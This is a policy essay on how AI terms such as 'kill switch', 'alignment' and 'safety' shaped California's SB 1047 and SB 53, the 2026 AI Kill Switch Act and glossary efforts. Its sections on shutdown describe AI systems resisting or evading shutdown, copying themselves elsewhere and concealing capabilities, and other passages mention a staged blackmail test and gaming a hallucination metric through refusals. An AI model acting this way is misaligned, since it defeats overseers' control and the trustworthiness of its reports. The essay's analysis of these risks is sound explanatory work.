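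The other passage is the duty to report deceptive models, which exempts tests designed to elicit deception. The drafters clearly knew about staged tests, though Anthropic's was only one of several they could have had in mind. A September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that legislators then narrowed the duty further, to deception that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the blackmail story influenced the wording of SB 53, it most likely helped exempt experiments like Anthropic's from the reporting duty.

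Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, which defines scheming, three months after the hearing. The statements published by Capitol Releases justify the bill by citing threats to national security, infrastructure, civil liberties and jobs. The real intrusions of 2026 drew a more direct response. CFO Dive reported that after Anthropic's disclosure, Representative Lori Trahan, already a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called for congressional hearings on AI safety, saying that "we can't run AI safety on the honor system".

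## Did calling SB 1047 a "kill switch" law help to defeat it?

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophes, including keeping the ability to turn a model off. Opponents called this ability a "kill switch" and warned that requiring it would devastate open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download, run and modify. The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill is a good test of whether a phrase can change an outcome because its drafts, the letters from both sides and the governor's stated reasons are all public.

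### What "full shutdown" covered

In its final form, the bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and to some modified versions of those models if the modification cost more than $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of that computing power. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause "critical harm", such as a cyberattack that killed many people or did $500 million of damage. They would not have been allowed to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Before training began, they would also have had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown".

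The meaning of "full shutdown" changed several times. In the 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), it meant stopping a model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". The drafters presumably meant the person responsible for the shutdown, but they didn't specify that, so someone who had downloaded a model could reasonably worry that its developer would have to remain able to switch off their copy.

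On 5 June the California Legislature limited the definition of a full shutdown to computers held by the original developer or by a company running a large computing cluster. It also added an exception for models released under certain standard licences, which the California Chamber of Commerce called "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". Later that month, the Assembly's privacy committee rewrote the definition so that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that runs a model instead of the model itself. A full shutdown now meant stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself, or all derivatives "controlled by a developer".

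That wording did not settle whether a shutdown had to include copies outside the developer's control. The bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a copy on a stranger's server was exempt because the developer didn't control it. But the same copy also counted as "a covered model" because it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the bill listed covered models without any condition about control. The text that the California Legislature passed in August fixed this by adding "controlled by a developer" after "a covered model" too.

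Other disputed provisions also changed, mostly in the August amendments. Calvin explained those amendments on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

| | April | Late June | Final, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a developer must be able to shut down | "All copies and derivative models" on computers held by "a person" | "A covered model", and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
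| Standard of safety | Tests that "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
| Knowingly false certification | Perjury | Perjury | Existing law on false documents |
| Maximum fine | 10% of development cost excluding labour, then 30% | Same | 10% of the cost of computing power, then 30%, and only after harm or an imminent threat |
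| Court orders to shut down or delete a model | Named in the bill | Named in the bill | No longer named, but courts could still grant injunctions |

"Reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, is the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Courts would have considered the quality of the developer's safety plan, how faithfully the developer followed it and how the plan compared with those of similar companies. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive". For a model that used $100 million of computing power, the maximum fine would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

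### The public claims, checked against the text

The best-known attack came from Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…*, an op-ed that Fortune published on 6 August. Li (2024) wrote that the bill would require all models above a certain threshold to include a mechanism "by which the program can be shut down at any time". She argued that programmers would hesitate to collaborate if they feared that "the programs they download and build on will be deleted".

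This was a possible reading of the April text, and one of two possible readings of the text in force that August morning. But no version required developers to put a switch inside the program. The fear of deletion had some basis, because the bill still let courts order a developer that broke the law to delete a model, though only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The order would have bound the violator, not everyone who had downloaded the model.

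The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful version of the argument. Its chief legal officer pointed out in a letter to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047* (2 August 2024), that the shutdown duty applied to covered models "whether in the control of the developer or not". That reading was defensible at the time. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which is generally critical of the bill's opponents, also treats this claim as "more ambiguous" than the others it examines.

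The firm's other arguments about the switch were weaker. It claimed that every model would need one, because developers can't know before training whether a model will be covered. But a company usually knows when it is about to spend $100 million on computing power. The firm also compared kill switches to back doors that hackers could exploit. This might be true of a switch built into a model, but a developer can shut down its own servers without adding a back door.

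Wiener had already answered earlier criticism on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He called the phrase "kill switch" "evocative but misleading" and wrote that recent amendments had made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. He evidently intended this, but the bill's text didn't make it clear until August.

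The claim about prison was worse. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that the startup accelerator Y Combinator organised a letter claiming that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". As Brookings explains, perjury in California means willfully stating something one knows to be false, so an honest mistake about a model would not have been a crime. Andreessen Horowitz complained, more fairly, that company officers would have to swear to judgements about the size of a risk. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that such a judgement was a lie, but an officer might still be nervous about signing it.

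The trade association NetChoice made further claims about shutdown, as did the AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open AI development, in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. Supporters also simplified the bill. Wiener told the two firms that the state could sue only if a developer had neglected its duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs", but at the time the bill allowed fines even if no harm had occurred.

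| Claim | Who made it | Compared with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must be able to shut down copies they no longer control | Li, Andreessen Horowitz | Arguable for earlier versions, wrong for the final bill |
| Shutdown must stop "all derivative models" | AI Alliance | Accurate only for the April wording, and leaves out its condition about control |
| Competitors could shut down open-source projects | NetChoice | Wrong |
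| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Y Combinator | Wrong |
| The bill creates criminal liability in some cases | Andreessen Horowitz | Accurate until August |
| Shutdown applies only to models the developer controls | Wiener, the Assembly committee | Accurate for the final bill, disputable in June and July |
| The state can sue only after a catastrophe | Wiener | Wrong, since even the final bill allowed fines for lesser harm or an imminent threat |

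The phrase "kill switch" was not itself wrong, but it was ambiguous. A treadmill has a kill switch, and so does a phone that its owner can disable remotely after a theft. Wiener had the first kind in mind, while open-source developers feared the second. Michigan Public (2024) used the phrase as a plain description when reporting the veto, and Brookings used it for models under a developer's control. The Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) avoided the ambiguity by describing a duty to be able to turn off models that companies "directly control".

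### Objections that needed no misreading

The bill created a difficulty for open models mainly through its rules on derivatives, rather than its shutdown clause. Even the final version required developers to take reasonable care that derivatives of their models would not cause critical harm, whether or not they controlled them. Brookings notes that determined people could remove the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might have decided that releasing a dangerous model openly was careless in itself.

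In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, the law professor Mark Lemley said it was "essentially impossible" for companies to track what others do to code they have released. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, opponents said that companies such as Meta might stop releasing models to reduce their liability, leaving startups without models to build on. Companies could have stopped releasing models for this reason even without any kind of kill switch.

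According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener answered that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks at the source without unduly burdening open models. Negligence law already applied to developers, so some of the liability would have existed without the bill. The final text excluded harms that a developer's model had not materially helped to cause.

The Assembly committee, which supported the bill, identified a technical problem with this responsibility for derivatives. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for a model until someone else had retrained it with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the original minimum. Much less retraining can change how a model behaves. The committee cited OpenAI's statement that changes begin after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens (pieces of words), and leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4's original training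 used 13 trillion:

200,000 ÷ 13,000,000,000,000 ≈ 1 ÷ 65,000,000

A developer would therefore have had to vouch for its model's safety even after others had given it millions of times more retraining than altering it required. The committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible" and proposed letting a regulator adjust the threshold starting in 2027.

House Science Committee Democrats raised a broader scientific objection, telling the Assembly's speaker that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to carry out the bill were "significantly underdeveloped". Others wanted Congress to act instead of California. Yoshua Bengio, who supported the bill, shared that preference but argued in a reply to Li that gridlock in Washington made state action indispensable (Bengio, 2024).

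Li and Andreessen Horowitz also called the bill's thresholds arbitrary, since the cost of training a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Li was right that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes. Wiener never intended it to, but someone who thought those were the urgent problems had a reason to want a different law.

### How much of the veto the phrase explains

Newsom (2024) argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting. He thought any solution should be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.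 He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Newsom did not mention shutdown, open-source models or perjury in his veto message, and his objections fit an accurate reading of the bill. A regulator could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but not the $100 million minimum cost, so the law would not have covered a cheap but dangerous model until the legislature amended it.

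A veto message doesn't reveal everything that influenced a governor, and reporting on the lobbying suggests how the misdescriptions might have reached Newsom. Lovely argues in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that national Democrats were the industry's most powerful allies and that they "had a big assist" from Li. According to Lovely, a congressional letter and a statement by former House speaker Nancy Pelosi prominently cited Li's op-ed. Neither the letter nor the statement mentioned that Li had founded an AI startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz, and Fortune didn't mention it either. The California Chamber of Commerce had promoted the op-ed the day after it appeared. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that when Newsom announced the veto, he said he was working with Li and other experts on what to do next.

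This is good evidence that Li was influential, but much weaker evidence that the phrase was. The op-ed also attacked the bill's size threshold, and that is the argument Newsom made in his message. By the time he decided, the legislature had removed both the ambiguity about copies and the penalty of perjury, and he vetoed the bill anyway. Legislators had heard the same claims about kill switches and prison and still passed the bill by a wide margin. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it, according to Axios, and Newsom began his message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

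Newsom's stated reasons for the veto may not be the whole explanation. A year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by the computing power used to train them, so he evidently didn't object to such thresholds in every law. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, but it is also less strict than SB 1047 in other ways, so his signature doesn't show that he vetoed SB 1047 because of the shutdown requirement.

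The misdescriptions therefore probably explain little of the veto, though they may have made it easier by giving prominent Democrats a respectable reason to oppose a Democratic senator's bill. Their effect on the bill's text is clearer. Brookings concludes that the legislature changed the bill partly to accommodate opposition caused by misconceptions. For example, critics had described "reasonable assurance" as a demand for proof that a model was safe, although the June text stated that it did not mean certainty. Brookings thinks this misdescription probably contributed to the term's replacement by "reasonable care". Not every concession came from a misreading, however. Anthropic understood the bill well enough, and it asked for the amendment that Brookings considers the most significant, a limit on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

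### The AI Kill Switch Act of 2026

Two years later, supporters of regulation adopted the phrase themselves. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, planned to introduce the "AI Kill Switch Act" on 23 July 2026. Lieu said it was "imperative that these AI systems have kill switches", and he republished the article on his House website.

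The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down, slow or suspend a model that the government considers too dangerous. The Secretary could issue an order after at least 10 deaths, $100 million in economic damage, a loss-of-control scenario, or an attempt by an AI system to conceal its capabilities or evade shutdown. The bill covers companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, and generally models that used at least $100 million of computing power. Fines could reach $20 million a day.

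The meaning of "kill switch" had changed as different people used the term. Under SB 1047, it meant a shutdown capability that a developer had to have and would normally decide when to use. Under Lieu and Moran's bill, companies would still have to build a way to shut down a model, but the government could order them to use it. That is closer to what the phrase had suggested to worried programmers in 2024. But a government order to an American company cannot stop copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

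Whether the name helps is uncertain. Two days before the bill's planned introduction, OpenAI acknowledged its models' part in the Hugging Face intrusion, so a switch sounded like an obvious remedy. The bill also had sponsors from both parties and the support of two groups that campaign for AI safeguards. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on the same day, would also let the government suspend a dangerous model, but it has a much less dramatic name and a higher threshold for suspension. If Congress prefers one bill to the other, it may be because of differences like the threshold and not the name.

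The phrase was already causing trouble abroad. According to Politico, Reuters reported the day before the planned introduction that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. The White House had recently imposed abrupt restrictions on new models. A foreign government that relies on an American model might take "kill switch" to mean Washington cutting off its hospitals or ministries, while an American voter is more likely to think of stopping a rogue machine.

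### Would the system accept being turned off?

SB 1047 and the 2026 bill mainly address whether people have the means and authority to stop a model. Alignment researchers also ask whether a capable system would resist. A developer can have a working off switch and a model that tries to prevent shutdown, perhaps by copying itself to another company's servers. Conversely, a downloaded model might stop whenever its user asks, even though its original developer cannot reach it.

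Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley studied the problem in 2016 with a simple model called the off-switch game. Suppose a machine is considering an action that it thinks is equally likely to be worth 6 points to its owner or to cost the owner 4. If it disables its switch and acts, the expected value is

0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1

If it leaves the switch alone, and the owner knows which case it is, the owner will allow the good action and prevent the bad one:

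0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3

A machine built to pursue its owner's goals, but uncertain what they are, does better by letting the owner turn it off. This advantage disappears if the machine is certain that its planned action is good, and shrinks if the owner often judges badly. A machine with a fixed goal of its own has no such reason to allow shutdown, because it usually can't achieve that goal while it is off.

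This research is about how to design a system's goals, which neither bill tries to regulate. Lieu and Moran's bill comes closest by treating an attempt to evade shutdown as grounds for a government order. But by then the model has shown that it may resist, so the order will work only if the company can still stop the computers running the model.

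## Can loose wording be useful, and do attempts to fix definitions work?

The phrase "kill switch" was useful to both opponents and supporters of AI regulation partly because it was vague. Some researchers think such vagueness should be corrected wherever possible, while others think it sometimes helps people work together.

### How a vague term misleads

Someone who doesn't know that "alignment" has several meanings can't tell which evidence is relevant to which concern. Training can improve a model's maths test scores while making it more prone to hallucination, and Jha and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini as models that hallucinate more often than an earlier one. A company could call such a model "better aligned" because it does maths as its developers intended, while a critic could call it worse aligned because it produces more falsehoods. A legislator couldn't tell from either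 result whether the model might resist being shut down.

Jha and colleagues advise researchers to tell policymakers which meaning they intend, and to describe rival concerns fairly even if they find them unconvincing. They also suggest narrower names for what experiments measure, such as "preference alignment" for whether a system's apparent preferences meet a stated standard. A sceptic could then question whether a model has preferences without dismissing the whole field.

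LaCroix and colleagues are more concerned with what speakers gain from ambiguity. "Alignment" is one of their examples of glosslighting. In public debate, the word suggests moral harmony between machines and people, but in a laboratory it often means that a model did well on a narrow substitute, such as a score for how well its answers match people's preferences. Suppose a company tells a committee that its chatbot is aligned, and the members take this as an assurance about ethics. If the chatbot later gives dangerous advice, the company can reply that it claimed only that the model was trained on people's preferences.

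LaCroix and colleagues hold researchers responsible for foreseeable misunderstandings of this kind and don't accept scare quotes or footnotes as an excuse. They prefer plain technical language, in the spirit of the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in the 1970s about programmers naming parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND". McDermott suggested a label such as "G0034", so that programmers would have to show that the part understood anything.

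Using a label like "G0034" is good discipline for programmers, but a senator would learn nothing from it. Literal descriptions can also understate what a system does. LaCroix and colleagues describe an "agentic" system as a loop that generates text, calls other software and repeats until it reaches a stopping point. This is accurate, but someone who had heard only about loops would have been poorly prepared for the intrusions of July 2026. Their paper is a philosophical argument and doesn't measure how often listeners are misled or whether any law changed as a result.

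### What a vague term makes possible

The best-known defence of loose shared concepts is a 1989 study by the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer. It covers the early years of Berkeley's Museum of Vertebrate Zoology, which depended on scientists, amateur naturalists, trappers and university administrators. These groups had different aims; the director, for example, was building a theory of how environments shape species, while many amateurs wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife. They could still cooperate over the same specimens and maps. Star and Griesemer called these "boundary objects", meaning things flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognise.

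The term "AI safety" worked somewhat like this at Bletchley, where governments with very different worries signed one declaration. But the museum also had strict rules for collecting. Trappers had to deliver each specimen in good condition, with a record of where and when it was caught, whatever they thought it was for. The Bletchley signatories agreed on no such procedure. The nearest equivalent came later, when the British and American institutes tested models together, which gave them common results to discuss.

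Bristow and colleagues make a related distinction between a concept and a conception. Most people accept the concept of justice but hold different conceptions of what it requires. Similarly, critics can reject a conception of AI safety that depends on a particular view of humanity's future and still help develop a better one. Even LaCroix and colleagues accept that shared metaphors can be productive. Psychologists' work on reward influenced computer scientists' learning algorithms, which then helped neuroscientists explain what dopamine neurons do. The three fields could build on each other's work without agreeing on whether a computer enjoys its reward.

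Fearnley and Habli see two benefits in the expansion of "safety". First, it gives engineers a reason to look for harms that depend on who uses a system, such as a chatbot's effect on a depressed user. Engineers who assess only the system's data and design may miss these. Second, because "safety" now covers so much, a developer writing a safety case has to specify which harms it addresses and for whom. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry developed safety cases more than sixty years ago, mainly for physical dangers.

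Broadening the term "AI safety" also has disadvantages. Reed Albergotti, in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, objected that the term was becoming a label for nearly every drawback of automation. Albergotti compared this to making the American workplace safety agency responsible for discrimination and layoffs as well as injuries. Fearnley and Habli add that the breadth has set researchers against each other and can encourage "safetywashing", in which a company presents a general improvement in its model as progress on safety. The broad definition also benefits safety cases only if developers list the harms they considered, and a regulator could require that list however "safety" is defined elsewhere.

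### Where safety and ethics research meet

If AI safety and AI ethics researchers worked on entirely different problems, a shared vocabulary would mostly hide the difference. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) tested whether they do, using 3,550 papers. The 1,770 ethics papers came from that field's two main conferences, and the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier survey and from laboratories and individual researchers. One author read the titles and abstracts in random order and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk and of remedy.

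The two fields had clear specialities. Ethics researchers wrote most about discrimination and often consulted affected people, which safety researchers hardly ever did. Safety researchers wrote more about controlling and monitoring AI systems. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven kinds of risk that both fields study:

- a lack of interpretability and explainability
- mistaken specifications of what a system should do or can do
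- unreliable benchmarks and results that others can't reproduce
- weak governance
- a lack of transparency about data
- systems meeting data unlike what they were trained on
- malicious use.

They found that the remedies overlap in five areas, including methods for learning what people value. Abstracts in the two fields have also become more similar, mostly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike.

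Some of the overlap may arise because the first category combines interpretability with explainability. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recognise that ethics researchers mostly want explanations so that someone can be held accountable after a failure, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. The two fields still share some methods. For instance, researchers in both use autoencoders to find bias in a model's internal representations or to identify the concepts it uses.

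The two communities work on similar problems, but each mostly cites its own members, according to a 2025 study by Roytburg and Miller that Jha and colleagues cite. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call one version of this "compartmentalized coexistence", in which groups share conferences and committees but talk past one another. Any boundary object carries that risk, since people can use the same word for years without discovering that they disagree. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the two fields start from specific shared problems, such as poor benchmarks, and leave their philosophical differences aside. This seems sensible, though their study doesn't test whether such collaborations succeed.

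### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

A common objection to using "AI safety" broadly is that the most frightening risks it covers take attention from the others. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people assess extreme risks, quotes a *Nature* editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The objection rests on the assumption that people's concern is limited, so more concern about one danger leaves less for another.

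Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between groups.

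Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be, though not every study asked all three questions. If the headlines about extinction distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have been lower.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted *P* value |
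|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The *P* value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The researchers adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses. By the usual standard of 0.05, the only clear change was a rise. The one fall, in the second study, narrowly missed that standard and did not recur in the larger third study. The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, as intended, by 0.28 points out of 5 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Throughout, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential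 ones.

The third study can also rule out a large distraction that its authors simply failed to notice. Its unadjusted *P* value for impact was 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.146, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly

0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146, or −0.18 to +0.40

A fall of more than about a fifth of a point on the ten-point scale is therefore unlikely, at least for this question.

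These experiments measured what members of the public thought just after reading a few headlines. They didn't test whether years of such coverage change people's priorities, or whether a legislative aide with time for only one briefing chooses bioweapons over biased hiring software. Budgets and committee time are more limited than public concern, so one issue could crowd out the other in government even if the public worries about both. Raji feared that lawmakers would neglect bias in this way, and the experiments don't refute that. But official interest in the two kinds of harm doesn't always move in opposite directions. In New Delhi, Kratsios rejected concern about equity and concern about "speculative risks" in the same speech.

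In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found support for this. Several of them work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have practical reasons both to learn what persuades people and to favour a broad meaning of "risk".

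### What became of the official definitions

Governments have tried several times to settle the vocabulary. NIST began a glossary in early 2022 and described it a year later in Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues (2023), *The Language of Trustworthy AI*. Of its 511 terms, 218 (43%) had at least two definitions. The compilers allowed up to five per term, plus a legal one, because their goal was "not to declare one specific meaning" but to make readers aware of several. The glossary could therefore alert a legislator to a dispute over a term but couldn't resolve it. On its *Glossary* page, NIST offers a beta version as a spreadsheet and promises a final release at a later date.

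Other agencies use NIST's glossary. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *AI Glossary* takes its definitions from NIST unless it notes otherwise. The U.S. Department of Transportation uses NIST's entry for "AI accountability", but its definition of AI goes back to a defence law and a 2019 executive order. The U.S. Department of Defense follows NIST in listing rival meanings, and gives three for "agent". These documents are all guidance. Colorado's 2024 AI law came closer to giving NIST's vocabulary legal force by referring to the agency's usage of "red teaming", but it didn't mention the glossary.

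The European Union and the United States tried to agree on a joint list of terms, as planned in the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022). According to the Center for Data Innovation, they wanted a shared understanding of words including "safety", "security" and "interpretability" so that their separate policies could work together. The list was not meant to be binding. The council's summary of a 2023 meeting, *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap* (2023), records that the council would keep "full autonomy" and "not produce standards".

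The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* defined 65 terms in its first edition, published in May 2023. After a public consultation drew 34 responses, the experts amended 24 terms and added 13, and Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* (2024) covered the result the following April. According to the second edition, the experts treated the lack of comments on 24 terms as evidence of an emerging consensus, although respondents may not have had time to comment on everything. The experts also set aside comments about "pending" terms, which had no fixed definition in legislation or official documents. They later reviewed those terms themselves, so outsiders had the least say over the terms that most needed settling. Neither "alignment" nor "red-teaming" appears in the second edition's table of contents.

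Definitions mostly moved from law into the list, rather than from the list into law. The experts based "training data" on the EU's AI Act and took "AI system" from the OECD. Their entry on human values begins "AI systems are not value neutral". Fifteen months later, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that were "neutral, nonpartisan tools". A new administration could ignore the agreed wording without consequences because no duty depended on it.

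The OECD's definition of AI is the most successful. The EU's AI Act closely follows its wording, that a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and California's SB 53 uses nearly the same words. Drafters needed to define AI to set what their laws covered, and they could borrow a definition that many governments had already accepted. They had no equally accepted text for "loss of control", which SB 53 leaves undefined.

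*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes another attempt to fix definitions, a "living glossary" that people would keep updating, like Wikipedia. It would record several meanings where they exist, with examples and common confusions. NIST had already promised regular updates and multiple definitions, so the format alone is unlikely to make this attempt succeed. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations helped to rank the paper's priorities, and clearer terminology came ninth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance.

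Gekker and colleagues have two more promising ideas. They would examine existing and proposed laws for ambiguous terms and take the results to legislative staff, so the work would reach people who write laws. They would also test whether readers understand a term better after seeing the proposed definition. Their proposal is too recent to judge by its results. They also warn against standardising terms too early, because some disagreements about words are disagreements about ideas.

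### When a precise definition fails

A definition can be clear when people write it and wrong a few years later. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT appeared. European standards bodies adopted it unchanged the next year, which obliged national standards organisations in 34 countries to implement it. DIN, the German standards institute, records in its *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* that work on a second amendment had begun by October 2025.

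Copying a definition from a draft law is risky because the definition may change before the law passes. The European Commission's *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence 2.0* included the definition of AI from the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. Legislators later replaced that definition with one based on the OECD's.

Precision can also invite companies to satisfy the wording and miss its purpose. Suppose a regulator defines a model's hallucination rate as the number of false answers divided by the number of questions asked, and sets a limit of 2%. A model answers all 1,000 test questions and gets 50 wrong, so its rate is 5%. Its developer then trains it to decline whenever it is unsure. It now answers 400 questions and gets 12 wrong:

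12 ÷ 1,000 = 1.2% of questions asked

12 ÷ 400 = 3% of answers given

The developer has followed the rule exactly and the model passes, although 3% of its answers are still false and it no longer answers most questions.

The obvious fix is to add a second measure that gets worse when a company games the first. China's 2024 chatbot standard, for example, requires chatbots to refuse forbidden questions and also limits how often they can refuse permitted ones. A law can also provide for updating definitions that go out of date. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year from 2027, though the legislature has to adopt them.
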